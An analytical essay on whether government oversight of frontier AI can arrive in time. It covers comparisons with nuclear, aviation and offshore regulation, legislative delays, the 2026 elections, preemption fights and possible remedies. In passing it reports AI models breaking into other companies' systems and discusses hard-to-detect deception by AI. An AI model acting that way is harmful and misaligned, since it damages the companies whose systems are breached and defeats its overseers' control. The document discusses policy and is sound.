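From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both, so differences between companies are unlikely to explain most of the gap. The commission attributed it to differences in regulation and safety culture. The comparison doesn't control for differences in working conditions between the Gulf of Mexico and the North Sea, but a fourfold gap is hard to dismiss. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said that any oil industry version of INPO would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

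The White House accord is more like the petroleum institute's standards than like INPO. AI companies will write their own minimum standards while lobbying over the laws that would replace them, and no common body will inspect or grade the companies.

AI developers also have less reason than nuclear operators to discipline one another. They do share a reputation with politicians and the public, since a serious accident at one company would increase pressure for rules that bind them all. But a customer who loses confidence in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic the same day, so one company's accident may benefit its rivals. Peer inspection would also be difficult because developers guard their methods. Anthropic removed some of METR's most informative evidence to keep it from competitors, so it is unlikely to want their engineers inspecting its work. Shared liability would give AI companies a stronger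 interest in one another's safety, but no law imposes it on them yet.

### Few companies, rare disasters and fast change

Levine and colleagues needed 818 workplaces to barely detect a 9 per cent fall in injuries, which are fairly common. A similar study of AI catastrophes would be hopeless, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and researchers, like insurers, could learn very little from years without a disaster.

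Having so few frontier AI developers makes intensive inspection affordable. OSHA can't station a team in every workplace, but a government could easily pay for a dozen examiners at each developer. Having so few also makes punishment harder. Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 plants and can shut one down without much effect on the state's economy, whereas blocking a leading AI company could disrupt thousands of businesses and government agencies that rely on its models. In this respect, a leading AI company is more like Boeing than a textile factory, and FAA managers repeatedly gave Boeing the benefit of the doubt.

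Aviation and nuclear power also became safer because people learned from accidents that society survived. The nuclear industry founded INPO after a partial meltdown, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash. If the first serious AI accident is much larger than these, or irreversible, the lessons will come too late.

AI changes so quickly that lessons from other industries are less reliable, even for smaller harms. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, yet it misunderstood one new piece of software on the latest version. Frontier developers replace whole models within months. A measurement of particles in boiler exhaust means much the same every year, but a test that exposed dangerous behaviour in one AI model may miss it in the next.

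Governments could still copy Gujarat's method on a smaller scale. If ten developers each filed two risk reports a year, each with 100 checkable claims, a regulator could assign auditors to them at random and recheck 400 of the 2,000 claims. It could then compare the error rate with that of auditors chosen by developers, and learn within a year or two whether assigning and paying auditors independently made the reports more truthful. It would take much longer to learn whether truthful reports made a catastrophe less likely.

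## Whether strong oversight can arrive in time

AI regulators would need a year or two to learn anything from an experiment like Gujarat's, and they may not have much longer than that. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that if AI keeps improving at its current pace for only another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Oversight arrives in time if it takes effect before developers make the decisions that matter most. These include handing AI research over to AI systems, and training or using a model that could cause a catastrophe if its safeguards failed. Rules that came after these decisions would still help with future models, provided earlier models had done no irreversible harm.

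Experts disagree by years about when developers will face these decisions. Hashim reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks AI might fully automate its own improvement in 2027. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect institutions to have longer to adapt. AI already does some of the work of developing AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that by June, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code.

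Safety work takes time, so a rule has to take effect well before the decision to increase safety investment. If the company in the opening example can usefully spend only $1 billion a year, a law that took effect a year before the decision would leave time for about a quarter of the $3.91 billion programme.

### The case for optimism

In late 2023, people who worried about AI had new reasons for hope. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted an international summit on it, and leading scientists had warned that AI might cause human extinction. Governments were paying attention even though AI had done little harm and barely affected the economy. Optimists inferred that rules would get stricter as AI's effects grew. If so, today's weak rules are poor evidence of how governments will respond to more powerful AI.

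Optimists also expected officials to see problems emerge and have time to adjust, because large companies were developing AI in stages and selling it to millions of people. They rejected the common story in which a small team builds a superhuman system and the public notices too late. If deception by AI systems proved hard to detect, for example, they expected evidence of the difficulty to accumulate and regulators to demand better tests. One forecaster gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would require sensible checks for deception in the most powerful models before 2035. The same forecaster worried more about clumsy rules than missing ones, and cited a 1998 copyright law that banned breaking digital locks even for people who infringed no copyright.

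Critics replied that the new policies existed because campaigners had worked hard for them, and that campaigners might stop if they believed regulation was coming anyway. However, the EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 and China began regulating generative AI in 2023, and fears of extinction had little to do with either. Governments therefore have other reasons to regulate AI too, but rules written for those reasons may do little to prevent catastrophes. Other critics pointed out that tobacco and asbestos companies had held off serious regulation for decades. Others feared that a sudden leap in AI capabilities would leave governments no time to adjust.

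### Voters and politicians since 2023

American policy has tightened since then, but not steadily. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two months later, Fox (2025) wrote in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* that the public was paying little attention to AI. In a 2024 survey, 75 per cent of American adults preferred safe development to racing for extremely powerful AI, but few cared enough to make it a political issue. Fox predicted a major public "wake-up moment" within one to three years.

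About 13 months later, Anthropic revealed what Claude Mythos could do, and an administration that had opposed AI regulation soon began restricting who could use frontier models. This is good evidence for the optimists' main claim, because officials with little interest in AI safety changed course when they faced a more capable model.

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

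The poll question combined two subjects, and the clearest results concerned data centres. Voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis which found that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements attacking technology companies or data centres. Someone who opposes a data centre because of electricity bills may have no view on how its owner tests AI models for biological weapons risks.

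Hostility to data centres might still slow AI development. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. But a shortage of chips gives a company no reason to use more of them for safety, and the company might cut safety research first.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in the first few months of 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, requiring testing and approval for the most powerful models. The day after the election, he thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require.

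The president is a bigger obstacle because Trump can veto any federal AI law (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so on Hashim's numbers Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks the midterm defeat could make Trump more willing to sign. If it doesn't, supporters may have to wait for the next president, who takes office in January 2029, beyond the year or two in Amodei's June essay.

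The optimists may therefore be right about the direction of policy but wrong about whether it helps. A strict American law passed in 2034 would fulfil the forecast about deception checks but come too late to affect decisions developers make in 2027.

### How long laws take

Amodei compares the slowness of legislatures to that of Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but now write most of the code at leading AI companies. The EU's AI Act took more than four years to become enforceable against the developers of such models.

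METR estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table's last column applies that rate to the time each law took.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Enforceable from | Total | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2026 | 64 months | about 560 times |
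| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | about 3 times |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | about 9 times |

The comparison is a little unfair to the EU. Its 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and the slow process gave legislators time to notice what had changed and add them during the negotiations. The comparison also makes California look faster than it was. The state's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Counting from the introduction of that bill, California took 23 months to get a weaker but enforceable law.

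Estimates of how long a takeoff would last vary even more. In the scenario behind Gan's model, it lasts 18 months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, once expected the decisive stage to take weeks or hours. If legislators introduced a bill only once an 18-month takeoff had begun, a bill that moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect two-thirds of the way through, and one that moved as fast as the RAISE Act would take effect after the takeoff had ended.

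The table shows how much the disputed date matters. It gives the chance that a bill introduced today would become enforceable law before the decisive moment, assuming that moment is equally likely to fall at any point within a given period.

| Speed of the law | Moment falls within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, like SB 53 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 22 months, like the RAISE Act | 8% | 63% | 82% |
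| 64 months, like the EU AI Act | 0% | 0% | 47% |

In the opening example, a law that gets the company to spend the right amount on safety saves society about $9 billion. If the law is worthless after five years, each month of delay up to then costs an average of $150 million. If it is worthless after two years, the average is $375 million.

### Evidence that comes too late

Governments have a legitimate reason to be slow, because people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei cites this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Ziosi describes the same problem for AI, where acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed. Anthropic chose to support only disclosure rules until the dangers were clearer. By June 2026, Amodei feared that even the governments that had begun to act were at least a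 year behind.

The optimists' argument also depends on people seeing what AI can do. That was a reasonable assumption when companies made money by selling each new model quickly, but it is weaker if the most capable models work mainly on AI research inside the company. Their effects on the public could remain small while the danger grew, and voters would have nothing new to react to. Outsiders first heard of Mythos by accident in late March 2026, when Fortune reported on draft material that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store. Anthropic published its own account on 7 April, but another developer might have kept quiet.

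Fox adds that companies have a reason to move quickly while few people are watching. If they expect stricter rules after a public awakening, they gain by becoming hard to restrain before it happens. They can do this by becoming important to the economy, supplying the armed forces and critical infrastructure, or using AI to speed up their own research. Fox says competition and a company's interest in its own survival would be enough to motivate this, even without bad intentions.

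The economy already depends heavily on AI. Roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterm elections. Investors may have feared limits on data centres more than safety rules, but a fall that large would make politicians hesitate to block a leading company's model.

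Industry money has been a weaker obstacle than pessimists might have expected, at least in elections. Gage counts $27.9 million of spending by groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million by groups that want AI safety rules or oppose the industry's political power. Leading the Future, a network funded by the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, lost all three competitive general-election races it chose. Much of the money on the other side also came from the industry, including $40 million that Anthropic gave to a nonprofit.

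Gage warns that the effect of this money is hard to separate from that of a Democratic wave that flipped more than 40 House seats. The wave might have defeated the industry's candidates regardless of spending. Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028. Election spending doesn't include lobbying, which may matter more once legislators argue over the details of a bill.

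### Who gets to make the rules

States have produced all the American laws on frontier safety so far, so federal preemption (a federal law that overrides state laws) could delay oversight instead of speeding it up. Trump, quoted by StateScoop, argues for preemption on the grounds that a company facing different rules in each state can't be expected "to get 50 Approvals every time they want to do something".

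In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*, senators shortened the ban to five years, then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Later that year, Trump asked Congress to put a federal standard in the annual defence bill, and that attempt failed too.

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department and other agencies to take action against state AI laws, as Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues explain in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025). The order created a task force solely to challenge such laws in court, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Axios judged in *What Trump could do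 next on state AI laws* (2025) that an order like this would have much less force than legislation, and reported that the idea divided Republicans. Illinois still passed its frontier law the following year.

The next federal proposals offered safety rules in exchange for preemption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Amodei is right about the pace of AI, states would have been unable to respond during the years when the most important decisions were likely to come.

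That month, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). The company's own draft, which leaked in October, would have replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois with rules many safety advocates considered too weak. Hashim explains that it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators, so only another act of Congress could have made the rules stricter.

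Within days, Anthropic promised to revise the draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports Amodei's account from December, in which some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting the company's approach and his staff went too far by writing a complete document with overly broad preemption terms. Amodei said that he had not read the document, that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, and that he would lobby in person over the coming months.

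His explanation is plausible, but it shows how a weak draft can circulate in Congress even when the head of the company behind it wants a stronger law. The draft also set no limits on the speed of development. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that Amodei's pacing ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language.

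Differing state laws place a real but modest burden on frontier developers. For example, the three states set different deadlines for reporting incidents, but a company can satisfy all of them by meeting the shortest. A federal law could set a common minimum and let states go further. State laws could then give people some protection if Congress set the minimum too low or took years to update it.

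### Whether incidents speed things up

Legislators often act after disasters, and AI has had some alarming incidents but no catastrophe. Anthropic disclosed Mythos's hacking abilities on 7 April 2026. The government already had the legal power to impose export controls, so it could use them to restrict the model 66 days later, a far shorter delay than for any of the laws in the table above.

Congress moved slowly after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into other companies' systems. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days later, but they took it from their June draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), so the incident can't have prompted it. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

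The incident had more effect on people who could act without a vote. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and the company paused some of its training. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the pacing statement. The White House accord came 70 days after the disclosure and had no means of enforcement. California's AB 1 came after 139 days and was still a bill that legislators had yet to debate.

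These two incidents suggest that an incident mainly speeds up measures that have already been prepared. A president can use an existing power and a legislator can introduce an existing draft, but neither can quickly create a working inspection agency. Two incidents are too few to establish a pattern, however, and other things were happening at the same time, including an election campaign.

Incidents may also direct attention to the wrong danger. Both of these involved hacking, so they strengthened the case for cybersecurity rules more than for testing whether models can help make biological weapons. If a government waits for an incident of each kind before acting, the first one could be large.

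### Ways to shorten the delay

Officials can act fastest with powers they already have. For example, they could use export controls or require independent audits in government contracts with AI companies. Such powers rarely fit the problem well, though. Export controls could stop a dangerous release in an emergency, but they only restrict who may receive a technology and don't set safety standards for it.

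Congress could also pass strict rules now that take effect only when AI crosses a stated threshold, such as a certain degree of automation in AI research. That would settle the political argument before the emergency began. The argument took eight of the 12 months between introduction and enforcement for SB 53, nine of 22 for the RAISE Act, and 37 of 64 for the EU's law. Most of the remaining time was for companies and regulators to prepare, so the threshold would have to be one that AI crosses months before it becomes dangerous.

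Companies would have good reason to dispute whether they had crossed such a threshold. METR's review of Anthropic's automated research showed how close the judgement can be. A threshold works better if it is based on something an inspector can check, and if companies have to prove that they remain below it.

Governments could train examiners before they have a law to enforce. ARI's blueprint calls for up to 12 examiners at each developer, so ten developers would need up to 120. Paying each examiner $400,000 a year, roughly what Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs, would cost $48 million a year. That is less than a third of what one month's delay costs in the opening example with a five-year period. If the law never passed, the examiners could still work on voluntary tests and investigate incidents.

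Fox would have governments fund alignment research directly while they wait for strong oversight. In 2025, he estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on aligning AI. If 11 governments that had set up or promised AI safety institutes contributed 1 per cent of their research budgets, spending would rise almost tenfold. Public money would help with research that companies neglect because rivals can use the results. But it wouldn't make any developer adopt an expensive safeguard or delay a model, and some companies might cut their own research in response.

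Moving faster increases the chance of getting the rules wrong. In the earlier example, a law that wasted 95 per cent of compliance spending left society $3.7 billion worse off than no law, while a good one left it $9 billion better off. Suppose a bill introduced today has a 40 per cent chance of being the wasteful kind, another year of study would cut this to 20 per cent, and either bill would take a year to become enforceable. If the decisive moment is equally likely to fall at any time in the next five years, waiting has an expected benefit of $3.9 billion, compared with $3.1 billion for acting now. If the window is two years instead, acting now is worth about $2 billion and waiting is worth nothing, because the law would become enforceable too late.

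The case for acting early is stronger if officials can correct a bad law quickly. ARI would have the regulator review its standards regularly, and a law could also expire unless Congress renewed it. Amodei wants policies that address the dangers emerging now and lay the groundwork for responding faster to new ones. His company's leaked draft would have made that harder, because it overrode the states' frontier laws and denied the federal regulator the power to set its own standards.
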